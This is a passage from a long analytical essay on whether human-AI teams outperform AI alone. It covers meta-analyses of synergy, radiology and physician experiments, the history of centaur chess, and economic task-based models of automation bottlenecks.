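Publication bias is less of a worry. If journals preferred positive results, the missing experiments would be failures, and the true average would be even lower than −0.23. Standard statistical tests found no such bias for synergy. They did find it for augmentation, so the 0.64 gain over unaided people is probably too high. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't adjust for it, and told reviewers that many adjustment methods overcorrect, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. One reviewer said that researchers tend to study tasks AI is good at, a bias these tests can't detect. It would make losses look more common than they are across all work.

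A larger limitation is that nearly all the experiments tested one way of working together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task each partner would do:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it had used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for therapists alone.
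- An AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- People edited summaries that an AI had written. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but below the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

The average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is better, but they make it plausible that having a human make the final decision causes part of the loss.

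Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) coded how each experiment in the same 74 papers was run. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Ten papers included conditions with feedback. Average synergy in those conditions was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure clearly differs from zero.

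The contrast was larger where participants also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. In those conditions, synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The data raise the odds that feedback matters there by a factor of 21, compared with 2.4 across all the studies. People may need to learn which explanations accompany right answers before explanations help them, which could be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference on average. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may be responsible.

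Learning may also reduce the loss without producing a gain. Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data for three studies and found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. A person who always follows a superior AI will only match its performance, so to do better they would have to learn which of its answers to reject.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

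*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows how an accurate AI can fail to help. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability that various conditions were present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experiment randomly varied whether they saw the AI's probability estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had.

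No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so accuracy means agreement with the averaged judgement of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would assign the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probabilities with those of unaided radiologists would have raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' assessments contained information that was missing from the AI's.

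However, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. In contrast, seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

The average effect was about zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Confident predictions from the AI that a condition was absent helped the radiologists, while uncertain predictions made them do worse. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't expect to do worse by having more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's evidence with their own in the wrong way.

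To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of the radiologists' final judgements:

log-odds (final) = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds (own judgement).

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A person who reasons correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the model that fitted best, d was 0.88 but b was only 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. The paper calls this automation neglect, and others call it under-reliance.

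The radiologists also counted some evidence twice. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, but both were based on the same X-ray, so much of what the AI detected was already part of that judgement.

An invented example shows the combined effect of these two errors. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 30%. The AI has picked up only the same shadow and also gives 30%. It has added no information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. Someone who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight would raise the estimate to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist raises it to 40%. If the radiologist's threshold for a follow-up is one in three, roughly what the participants' decisions imply, that increase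 leads to an unnecessary follow-up.

In this case, underweighting the AI limits the damage from double-counting. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about overlap, would make their answer worse. In other cases, underweighting is the only error. If the radiologist sees nothing informative and stays at 10%, while the AI's estimate of 1% is well founded, the same weights lower the answer only to about 7%.

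Other work supports both parts of this account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people hold on to their initial assessments even though the AI is often more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an informative AI prediction can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. In a related model, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), whether the AI helps a team, hurts it, or should work alone depends on both its capability and the amount of overlap.

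People can also rely on AI too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion attributed to an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

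Radiologists can both neglect AI and follow it into error, because they can give it too little weight overall and still give it too much in the cases where it is wrong, when any weight does harm. The form of the advice may matter too, since Dratsch's readers saw a definite category and Agarwal's saw a probability. In the review formula from the previous section, under-reliance means more false overrides and over-reliance means fewer corrected errors. A warning not to trust the AI is likely to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

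Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how a hospital should divide the cases, given how radiologists behave. For each X-ray, a rule uses the AI's probability to assign the decision to the AI, to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, or to one who doesn't. A radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing a diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As that cost rises, the share of cases that involve a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should work without seeing the prediction. Dividing the cases this way leads to fewer costly errors than using the AI alone. So radiologists who added nothing when they saw the AI's predictions could still improve the overall result in about half the cases if they worked separately from the AI.

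In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring points out that a slightly weaker AI can make a better team if it learns from information the person doesn't already have, because the person then won't count the same information twice. Developers who choose the model that scores best alone may therefore get a worse team.

### Physicians working with a language model

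The AI in the radiology experiment produced a list of probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI. A chatbot can give its reasons and answer questions, which might help people use it better. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues have since extended *First, do NOHARM* (2025) with a randomised experiment from April 2026 that allows a comparison of all three performances. In it, 101 American physicians wrote management plans for patient cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked.

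The researchers scored each plan against a list of actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful. Plans lost marks for leaving out important actions as well as for recommending dangerous ones. Physicians did better with AI than without it, but they still scored below leading language models that answered the same 100 cases alone. The result was again augmentation without synergy, this time in an open-ended writing task of the kind that had looked promising in the meta-analysis.

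Physicians who used the chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, so over-reliance wasn't the main problem. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual plans or the recommendations alone. The physicians' plans must therefore have contained worthwhile actions that the model hadn't mentioned in those conversations. This doesn't prove that the combined plans would also beat the best models working alone from a full prompt, which is the comparison needed to establish synergy.

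The scoring probably favours AI somewhat. Language models generated the list of possible actions that the specialists rated, and the automatic grader counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A busy physician may not write down follow-up advice that a chatbot spells out. The models also weren't a randomised arm, though they answered the same cases. These limitations don't explain why physicians passed over good advice that was on their screens.

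Teams of people and language models sometimes outperform the models alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the novices scored 0.42 and the best model alone scored 0.61. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, the novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. The paper suggests that going back and forth with a model is especially useful for less structured problems. Alternatively, people may add more when the models are usually wrong, as they were on the exam, which would be consistent with the review formula. Models have improved since, so the novices' advantage on the exam may not have lasted.

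### From single decisions to long projects

Some technical work closely resembles these experiments. An engineer who approves or rejects a change written by an AI agent is making a final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and can double-count evidence as a radiologist does. If the agent reports that all the tests pass, and the engineer looks at the same test results and feels more confident, the engineer is counting one piece of evidence twice. Running the program on a customer's data would provide new evidence. Reviewing the change before reading the agent's summary would provide evidence that is at least partly new.

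Projects also differ from experiments in ways that could help the team. Programmers get constant feedback from crashes and failed tests, whereas most participants in the experiments never learned whether they had been right. Projects also last long enough for people to discover what an agent does badly, so they can divide the work accordingly. Only three of the 106 experiments arranged such a division in advance.

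A long project also magnifies small differences in accuracy. In a project of 50 steps, where errors are independent and any error ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish without an error in 61% of attempts. If a person's involvement raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the share of error-free attempts rises to 78%, and if it lowers the rate to 98.5%, the share falls to 47%. An experiment with 30 trials per participant could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point in either direction. Errors do less damage in real projects because people and agents can go back and repair them, but the result then depends on who notices the mistakes, which experiments on separate cases don't measure.

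Rare, serious errors are harder still to study. One of the meta-analysis's reviewers objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to guard against such errors, and that even a rate of 0.1% "can cripple software systems". In a session of 30 trials, about 3% of participants would encounter an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth including people who prevent rare disasters even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, but their data can't show whether people prevent them.

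The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that the person or the AI couldn't do alone, because it needed a score for each. That excludes much of research and engineering, where a team may finish something that neither partner could have finished alone. Few researchers have run controlled comparisons on this kind of work. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) tested whether a language model could improve on published results in economic theory, and the model worked without a human collaborator. The paper grants that real collaboration would probably be interactive, but calls it "difficult to test experimentally". Each attempt takes a long time, the people involved differ greatly in skill, and someone who has solved an open problem, with or without the AI, can't approach it fresh a second time.

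## How human-computer teams lost their edge in chess

Testing whether a human partner helps is easier in chess than in research. Players can start a new game at any time, every game ends with a score, and people have played serious games with computer help since 1998. In that time, human-computer teams went from winning tournaments against computers playing alone to having, at best, a lead too small to measure.

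### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, after losing to him 4 to 2 in 1996. It was not yet far stronger than the best humans. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Grandmasters start at about 2500, and Kasparov peaked at 2851. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated from the quality of Deep Blue's moves that it played the 1997 match at about 2850, give or take 190 points. Computers then became clearly stronger than the best humans. In 2005 the Hydra machine scored 5½ out of 6 against the grandmaster Michael Adams, and in 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 to 2.

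In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game. According to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, he drew the first match, in León, Spain, 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had earlier beaten 4–0 without computers. The computers seem to have cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation. Since both men had a computer, the match didn't test whether a person with a computer would beat a computer alone.

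In freestyle tournaments, people, programs and centaurs (a person and a program playing together) all entered the same event, so their results could be compared. The largest series was the PAL/CSS tournaments, eight online events held between 2005 and 2008. In the first, in June 2005, two Hydra machines running on 16 and 32 processors were eliminated before the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, beat a grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, in the final. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400. By the Elo formula, Cramton playing unaided would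 be expected to score about one point in 100 games against a grandmaster.

Kasparov's lesson from this became known as Kasparov's law: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone." *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) recounts that he also thought skilful handling of several engines (chess programs) could make up for weaker chess. One tournament settled by short matches is weak evidence for a law, because it shows that such a team could win but not how often it would.

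The part about weak humans has better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in conventional chess, centaur chess and engine chess, where programs play by themselves after people have selected and tuned them. Skill at chess predicted success only in the conventional events. Some people did consistently better than others in the centaur and engine events, but the skill responsible was unrelated, or even negatively related, to chess ability. Because the study compares people with one another, it doesn't show that any of them improved on an untuned engine.

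Human-computer teams kept winning the PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments even though chess programs were by then superhuman, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024). Computers playing alone sometimes came close. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control finished first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then came sixth in the ten-player final, which Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

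Another large event, the Freestyle Battle, ran online from February to April 2014. Its thirty invited entrants all played each other, with 90 minutes each per game plus 15 seconds a move. The winner, "Intagrand", scored 20½ out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand was a team of four people, while Alvin Alcala, who finished one point behind, played without human helpers (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014).

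### What the people did

The 2005 winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and no help from titled players. They prepared openings, compared the engines' suggestions, decided where to spend their time, and looked for positions that engines misjudged. Each of these contributions later lost most of its value, for different reasons.

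The human advantage in opening preparation lasted longest. Before the 2005 final, Stephen had tried out one opening in hundreds of practice games. In the decisive game, the team was still playing prepared moves at move 16 and had two minutes more on its clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used about six. Preparation still mattered in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had beaten lone engines 24 times, 20 of them with the white pieces, which give a player more control over the opening. But people can do this work before the game and give it to the engine. The lone engines of 2014 already played from specially prepared opening books, which count as instructions.

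People also gained from comparing engines with different strengths. Cramton and Stephen each analysed different lines, then checked them mainly with Shredder and Fritz. In 2014 Nickel found players using Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for its positional judgement and Komodo for endgames. In round 9 Erdogan Günes trusted his engines and passed over a winning queen check because several of them scored it as a draw. His opponent had Komodo running and saw the danger while Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move.

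The economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess in his book *Average Is Over*, expected this contribution to outlast the others. But in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he predicted two difficulties. People would have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement between the best programs. And as the programs neared perfection and lost their recognisable weaknesses, it would get harder to tell which one to trust. The method also works better when there are several good engines. Nickel recalls that it mattered less to players between 2007 and 2010, when one engine, Rybka, dominated.

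A person can save time by telling the engine to make an obvious recapture at once, but also needs time to read its analysis and enter the moves. Nickel points out that an engine playing alone saves up its 15 seconds a move while it is still in its opening book, and keeps calculating during the opponent's turn. Cowen wrote that humans had added nothing for some time in games played at 30 or 60 seconds.

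The 2005 winners thought one of their strengths was overcoming the "horizon effect", in which an engine misjudges a position because the consequences lie beyond the moves it has searched. In the decisive game, they rejected a pawn move that nearly every engine ranked first and instead moved their queen to induce Black to misplace his queen. Faster machines and better software later let engines search further ahead, leaving fewer misjudged positions for a person to find.

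Human mistakes didn't become rarer in the same way. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games from 2014 that were decided by a wrongly entered move. In one, a rook went to the wrong square instead of making a capture, which let White keep his queen. One player, short of time, assumed he had blundered and resigned a position that was only slightly worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi use the term "asymmetric error channel" for a person who has few chances left to improve a superior choice but plenty to spoil it. In the review formula, such a person is checking an AI that has passed the break-even point.

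Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated how the advantage disappears. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong club player, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" picked one. Each pairing played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a point. When the partners were nearly equal, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. The team scored about 50% with a much stronger engine as manager, and 54% with a manager trained only on game results.

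The researchers then made Leela stronger and left Maia as it was. After the first increase in strength, the team still beat Leela alone, but by a smaller margin. After the next two, neither manager produced any gain. But an "oracle", which had access to how both partners and the opponent would play on, still produced a considerable gain in the most lopsided team. So the weaker player still had some better moves to offer, but the managers failed to identify them. No such oracle exists in a real game. The simulation also leaves out most of what freestyle players did, since Maia can't prepare openings or consult a third engine.

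### Regan's study of move quality

Game results depend on opponents, pairings and luck. In Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the moves themselves are the evidence, an approach that Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), had developed for human players. Regan had Stockfish 4, an engine newer than anything the 2005–2008 teams had used, analyse each position to a depth of 19 half-moves. He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. He then calculated three figures for each performance of at least 100 moves:

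- the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice;
- the average error per move, in Stockfish's evaluation;
- the same error, scaled to count for less when one side already had a clear lead.

The main comparison was between 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half the top places in each ranking. When ranked by matching moves, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. When ranked by either measure of error, they took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

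Teams found the best move much more often than engines did, yet their errors were no smaller, partly because they had less time. The engine matches with the smallest errors allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds a move. Teams comparing several engines may also tend to choose the move most of them recommend, which a later engine is likely to choose too. That would raise the teams' matching score even if they were no stronger.

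Regan judged the moves with Stockfish, which avoids a bias in an earlier version of the study. That version used Rybka 3, and many of the teams had themselves played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did, although Regan argues that a shallow analysis still tracks the overall quality of play. He also concedes in his 2017 paper that ratings based on move quality measure accuracy better than they measure the difficulty a player creates for the opponent. They would therefore miss skill at steering a game towards positions that engines misjudge. The study is decent evidence that the best teams of 2005–2008 played at least as well as the best lone engines, but it can't show how the two compared after that.

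### When did the teams stop winning?

By November 2013, Cowen reported, some members of a computer chess forum believed that people no longer added anything at 90 minutes a game, although they still did at a day per move. The Freestyle Battle, played at almost that speed a few months later, points mildly the other way. These are the centaurs' results against lone engines after 18 rounds, from Nickel's counts:

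| Lone engine | Games | Centaurs won | Drawn | Centaurs lost | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. But the centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games. Giving the two colours equal weight lowers their score to about 54%, or a lead of about 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 60% for the score. The result slightly favours the centaurs, but they may have had no advantage.

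The two sides also had unequal equipment. Most players used two computers, often with four or six processor cores each, and some had far more. The private engine Cryptic ran on machines with 16, 20 or more cores, and centaurs could only break even against it. People also chose each round whether to play as a centaur, and some let an engine play alone just because they were busy. A controlled test would give both sides the same engine, computer, opening book and time limit, and add a person to only one side. Few events have come close to this. Ciancarini and Pareschi found 84 separate lines of chess research published since 2023, and only seven evaluated whether people and machines complement each other.

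Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to help, because players have days for each move and the international federation's rules allow engines. Its 32nd world championship final ran for more than two years and ended in 2022. Of the 136 games, 119 were draws. The other 17 overstate how often players won through play, because one player withdrew and another resigned a level position. 200 Open Games' *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) excludes those games and counts three wins among the 119 that remain, two of them due to one-move blunders. The champion, Jon Edwards, won twice. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one opponent seems to have entered the wrong move and the other was the player who forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game, without success.

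All these players had engines, so the draws don't directly show how teams compare with engines alone, but they do show how hard that would be to measure. If a team drew 95% of its games against a lone engine, won 3.5% and lost 1.5%, it would score only 51%, and it would take about 1,000 games to have a good chance of detecting that advantage. Organisers of engine tournaments partly address this by starting games from unbalanced positions. Even so, Stockfish beat Leela by only 50½ to 49½ in one such final, with 81 draws, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish continues to dominate computer chess, wins TCEC S14*.

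Draws also limited how much a person could add. Regan argues that if a strong engine can draw some fixed share of games against any opponent, there is a limit to how far above it anyone can be rated. If that share is 90%, a perfect player would score at most 55% against it, a rating lead of about 35 points. A human partner may therefore find better moves but be unable to turn them into wins.

Some correspondence players still claim an edge. In the interview *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), the American master Wolff Morrow said that he had used the same computer since 2008 and that merely copying an engine would not take anyone to the top. He sorts candidate moves by type, makes the engine examine ideas it had passed over, and doesn't always play its first choice. He was certain that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, would not beat him in a correspondence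 game if he had an engine.

That may well have been true, but with so many draws, not losing is weak evidence of an edge. Morrow used an old computer, so his method may make up for slow hardware, or a sound opening and any modern engine may be enough to hold a draw. He said that draws were increasing and that this form of chess "won't last much longer". The correspondence master who writes 200 Open Games is more pessimistic. He thinks an expert might make an engine very slightly stronger, provided the expert has the sense not to overrule it in critical positions. He expects to have virtually no chance of beating a much weaker player who simply follows Stockfish from a sound opening.

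When teams lost their edge depends on how much time players had. In games of a minute or less, teams had lost it well before 2013. In 90-minute games, they were ahead until about 2008 and perhaps still in 2014. In correspondence chess, teams may still have had an edge in 2018, but by 2022 it hardly showed in the results of the top event.

### Pricing the human in compute

A comparison on equal hardware still leaves out what the person costs. One can ask instead how much extra compute (processing power) the engine would need, playing alone, to do as well as the team. Let E(C) be the engine's rating with an amount of compute C, and T(C) the team's rating with the same amount. The person is then worth a multiplier m, where

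E(m × C) = T(C).

If each doubling of compute adds g rating points and the team is rated D points above the engine alone, the engine would need m = 2^(D/g) times as much compute to match the team. The person adds nothing when m is 1 and does harm when m is below 1.

Nickel's account of the game that Günes failed to win allows a rough estimate of how much a person could help the engine in a single position. Unaided on an ordinary four-core machine, Stockfish took three minutes to find the winning check. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves, it found the crucial follow-up in about half a minute. Suggesting that line would therefore have helped about as much as giving the engine six times the computing time. Over a whole game the benefit would be smaller, because the engine also has to spend time on suggestions that lead nowhere.

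For whole games, the 2014 results give a lead of about 30 points once corrected for colour. To illustrate with invented gains, m would be 1.4 if doubling the compute added 60 points, and 8 if it added only 10. The gain from extra search shrinks as engines improve. Regan describes early experiments with the program Belle in which each additional half-move of depth added about 200 points at first, and less beyond a depth of seven. Matching a fixed lead therefore takes a larger increase in hardware as engines approach perfect play, even though the actual lead is disappearing.

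Extra computing may still cost less than a person. If the computing for one game costs $2, and a person helps as much as eight times the computing would, replacing that person costs another $14. Three hours of an operator's time at $30 an hour costs $90. A participant in the *Cyborg Periods* discussion was making this comparison when they guessed that extra hardware could make up for the human. The games against Cryptic fit the guess, though Cryptic was a different engine as well as being better equipped.

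Better software can replace the person too. Regan cites an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware 50 times faster. Ten years of programming therefore improved play more than a 50-fold increase in computing power, and a human partner at ordinary game speeds could not plausibly add nearly that much. If an operator helped as much as an eightfold increase in computing power, a new version of the engine would probably overtake the team within a few years.

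### Were there 15 to 20 years of centaur chess?

Amodei said in February 2026 that human-computer teams were on top 15 to 20 years ago, which would be 2006 to 2011. The first half of that period is well supported, since teams were winning the PAL/CSS events until 2008. There is much less evidence for 2009 to 2011, although the 2014 results make it plausible that good teams were still slightly ahead.

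Fifteen years would be too long an estimate for the centaur period. The count would have to start in 1998, when Kasparov's match did not test a team against a lone engine, and run until at least 2013. For part of that time, strong players could also still match engines without help, as Kramnik did when he drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002. Tournaments between teams and lone engines clearly support a period of three years, from 2005 to 2008, or about nine years if the 2014 results are accepted. Only evidence from correspondence chess could extend the period much further.

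### What carries over to technical work

Chess programs beat the best humans before they beat the best human-computer teams. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, and such teams were still winning tournaments two years later. Engineers may therefore still add value when an AI outscores them on a programming test. Time should also matter much as it did in chess, with a person more likely to improve a design that takes a month to settle than a decision that an agent must make in seconds.

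Chess programs improved under unusually favourable conditions. The rules never change and every game produces a score, so developers can test a small adjustment over a huge number of games and keep it if it helps. Some engineering work is similar, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. Choosing how to organise a company's data is much harder to test, because faults may take years to appear and nobody can rerun those years with a different design.

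More compute can replace the human in chess because everything relevant to a move is on the board, apart from what a player knows about the opponent. But if only one engineer knows that a customer plans to shut down a server, more compute can't supply that knowledge, so the multiplier m has no upper limit for a decision that depends on it.

Chess is also a single task with a fixed goal, so players don't have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing or whether to work on something else. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that as machines take over choosing moves, people can shift to setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. The people who tuned engines in Krakowski and colleagues' data had made part of that shift. But software can also learn to choose and tune programs, so the shift may not last.

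*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) records an exchange about how far the chess experience generalises. The writer Gwern had predicted that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to the whole range of human work. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from chess either when centaurs were winning. The reply doesn't support the ten-year figure, but it is fair, because the amateurs' victory in 2005 can't show that human-machine partnerships last if chess is too special to show that they end quickly.

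## Task-based models of automation and the last human tasks

Engineering and research, unlike chess, involve many different tasks. Someone has to find out what a customer needs, design a solution, build it, test it and decide when it is ready, and AI may take over some of these tasks years before others. Economists who study automation therefore model work as a set of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. Their models show how much the remaining human tasks can slow down everything else, and what a person's time is worth once AI is better at every task.

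### Who does each task

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early task-based model of automation in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives a simple version in which only labour can do a task until someone works out how to automate it. After that, one unit of capital (machines or compute) can do what one unit of labour did.

Firms won't automate a task just because they can. Suppose an hour of a person's time costs w and completes h units of the task, while an hour of machine time costs r and completes m units. The machine gets the task if its cost per unit is lower:

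r/m < w/h.

A person who costs $60 an hour and writes three test reports an hour costs $20 per report. The rule would assign the task to an AI system that writes only one report an hour but costs $5 an hour, provided its reports are as good. Because the rule compares costs, it identifies the cost end point for each task, which can come while the person is still faster.

Zeira's model implies that as automation spreads, growth should speed up and a larger share of income should go to the owners of capital. Aghion and colleagues point out that growth and capital's share were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that this might be because people invent new tasks as quickly as they automate old ones. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans describes people in their framework as having an advantage over machines in the new tasks.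 Programming was once such a task. People may not have this advantage in future tasks, because a general AI system might be able to do a new task as soon as someone thinks of it.

### How much the remaining human tasks slow the rest

Output also depends on how the tasks combine. Economists often use this formula:

Y = (s₁X₁^ρ + s₂X₂^ρ + … + sₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i done, relative to the amount before automation, and sᵢ is task i's share of the original work time. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other.

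When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without extra eggs. When σ is 1, each task's share of spending stays the same as prices change. Above 1, output can keep growing even if one of the tasks stops. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on values below 1, where the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output.

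In May 2026, Gans reports, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. With fixed proportions, that 10% sets a strict limit. If a share h of the original work time stays at human speed and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. For a job that used to take 100 hours, of which 10 stay human, even instant completion of the other 90 leaves 10 hours of work. The whole is therefore at most ten times faster. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

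The limit is less strict if the team can change the mix of tasks. For other values of σ, the overall gain U is

U = (h + (1 − h)·s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

which becomes s^(1−h) when σ is 1. With 10% of the time staying human, the gains are:

| Speed-up of the other 90% | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 28 | 63 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | No limit |

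A researcher who used to spend a tenth of the week choosing experiments, and now spends all of it that way, can choose ten times as many. With fixed proportions, output can rise no more than tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it can rise further because AI can run many more variations of each chosen experiment.

Jones (2026) uses a similar example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will speed up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) look for the same pattern in American economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the main benefit of automating a task comes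 from moving it to machines that improve quickly.

Critics mostly dispute how soon AI will automate the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a projection from Jones and Tonetti's paper that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, and attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that even the fastest scenario Jones considers has annual growth reaching only 13% by 2040. It predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. The table above contains no dates, so both sides could accept it and still disagree this much.

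### Estimating uplift from eight times as much code

The elasticity for AI research is hard to measure directly. But Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found in 2026 that one estimate of researcher uplift hardly depends on it. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do everything to be as productive as researchers with AI. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to.

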